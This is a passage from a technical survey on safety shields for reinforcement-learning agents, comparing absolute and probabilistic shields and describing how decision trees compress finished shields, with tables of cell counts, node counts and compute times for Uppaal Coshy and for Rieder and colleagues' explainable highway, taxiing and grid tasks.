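This method also gives absolute safety and cannot represent probabilities. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone example in which the rules allowed wind so strong that a collision was unavoidable. Another explanation showed that the rules let the wind reverse direction from one step to the next, which is unrealistic. An engineer would have to rule out such winds before a shield could exist. In an MDP, the engineer could instead give them a low probability, and a shield with a suitable threshold would allow the remaining risk.

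The method also covers only rules whose solution is computable in principle, which limits how numbers can carry over from one step to the next. This could be a serious problem for vehicles, because their next position depends on their current one.

### Decision trees for finished shields

A decision tree for a shield has a condition such as "speed below 3" at each inner node and a set of allowed actions at each leaf. Its conditions can compare whole numbers, while a BDD tests one bit at a time. However, the tree must repeat identical subtrees that a BDD would store only once.

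*Uppaal Coshy* describes an algorithm that turns a shield for a continuous system into such a tree. The algorithm starts with one region per grid cell and repeatedly expands a region over neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. The expanded region must remain a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and must not overlap a finished region or cut another one into several pieces. The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest tree, but its tree allows the same actions as the original table.

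| System | Cells | Regions | Time to compute the shield (s) | Time to merge the cells (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 | 53 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 | 21 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 | 1.5 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ball has 481 times fewer regions than cells, but this ratio overstates the reduction. Half of the cells represent a ball that has already stopped, which is the unsafe outcome, so they are trivial to merge. Memory use also falls much less than the number of entries. With one bit for each of the two actions, the table takes about 360 KB. A tree with 2,972 leaves and 2,971 inner nodes takes about 95 KB at 16 bytes per node.

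The program computes the table by sampling points from each cell, and any errors in the table carry over to the tree. None of the shields failed in 10,000 test runs, which gives 99% confidence that at least 99.47% of runs are safe.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use decision trees to show people why a shield blocks an action. They compute the risk of every action in every state with Tempest, then learn a tree that matches the resulting shield exactly. In their driving tasks, a car must keep its distance from other vehicles, and in their taxiing tasks, an aircraft must stay near a centre line.

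| Task | Table entries | Nodes in a single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 |

A tree with 555 nodes is still too large for a person to read, so Rieder and colleagues split it into two levels. One tree sorts the states by how dangerous they are, and a smaller tree for each group of risky states shows which actions the shield allows. For the largest highway task, the upper tree has 57 nodes and the lower ones have 45 on average. This makes each explanation shorter but doesn't necessarily save memory, since a complete shield needs all the lower trees.

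The shields in the table all have a threshold of 0. Rieder and colleagues also tested a probabilistic shield, with a threshold of 0.075, for an agent crossing a slippery grid with holes. On grids of up to 50 by 50 cells, the trees in their two-level method were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield stored as a table.

These trees are small partly because they can use conditions that an engineer supplies, such as the distance to the nearest hole. The program needs a map of the holes to check that condition, and the node count doesn't include the map. This matters less on the highway, where the distance to another car is a simple subtraction.

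Computing the shield took up to 50 seconds on the highway and about 15 seconds on the largest grid, and learning a tree took between 1 and 17 seconds. The trees could help a robot with little memory use a shield computed on a larger machine. But both tree methods start from the finished table, so they are no use if the larger machine runs out of memory before completing it.
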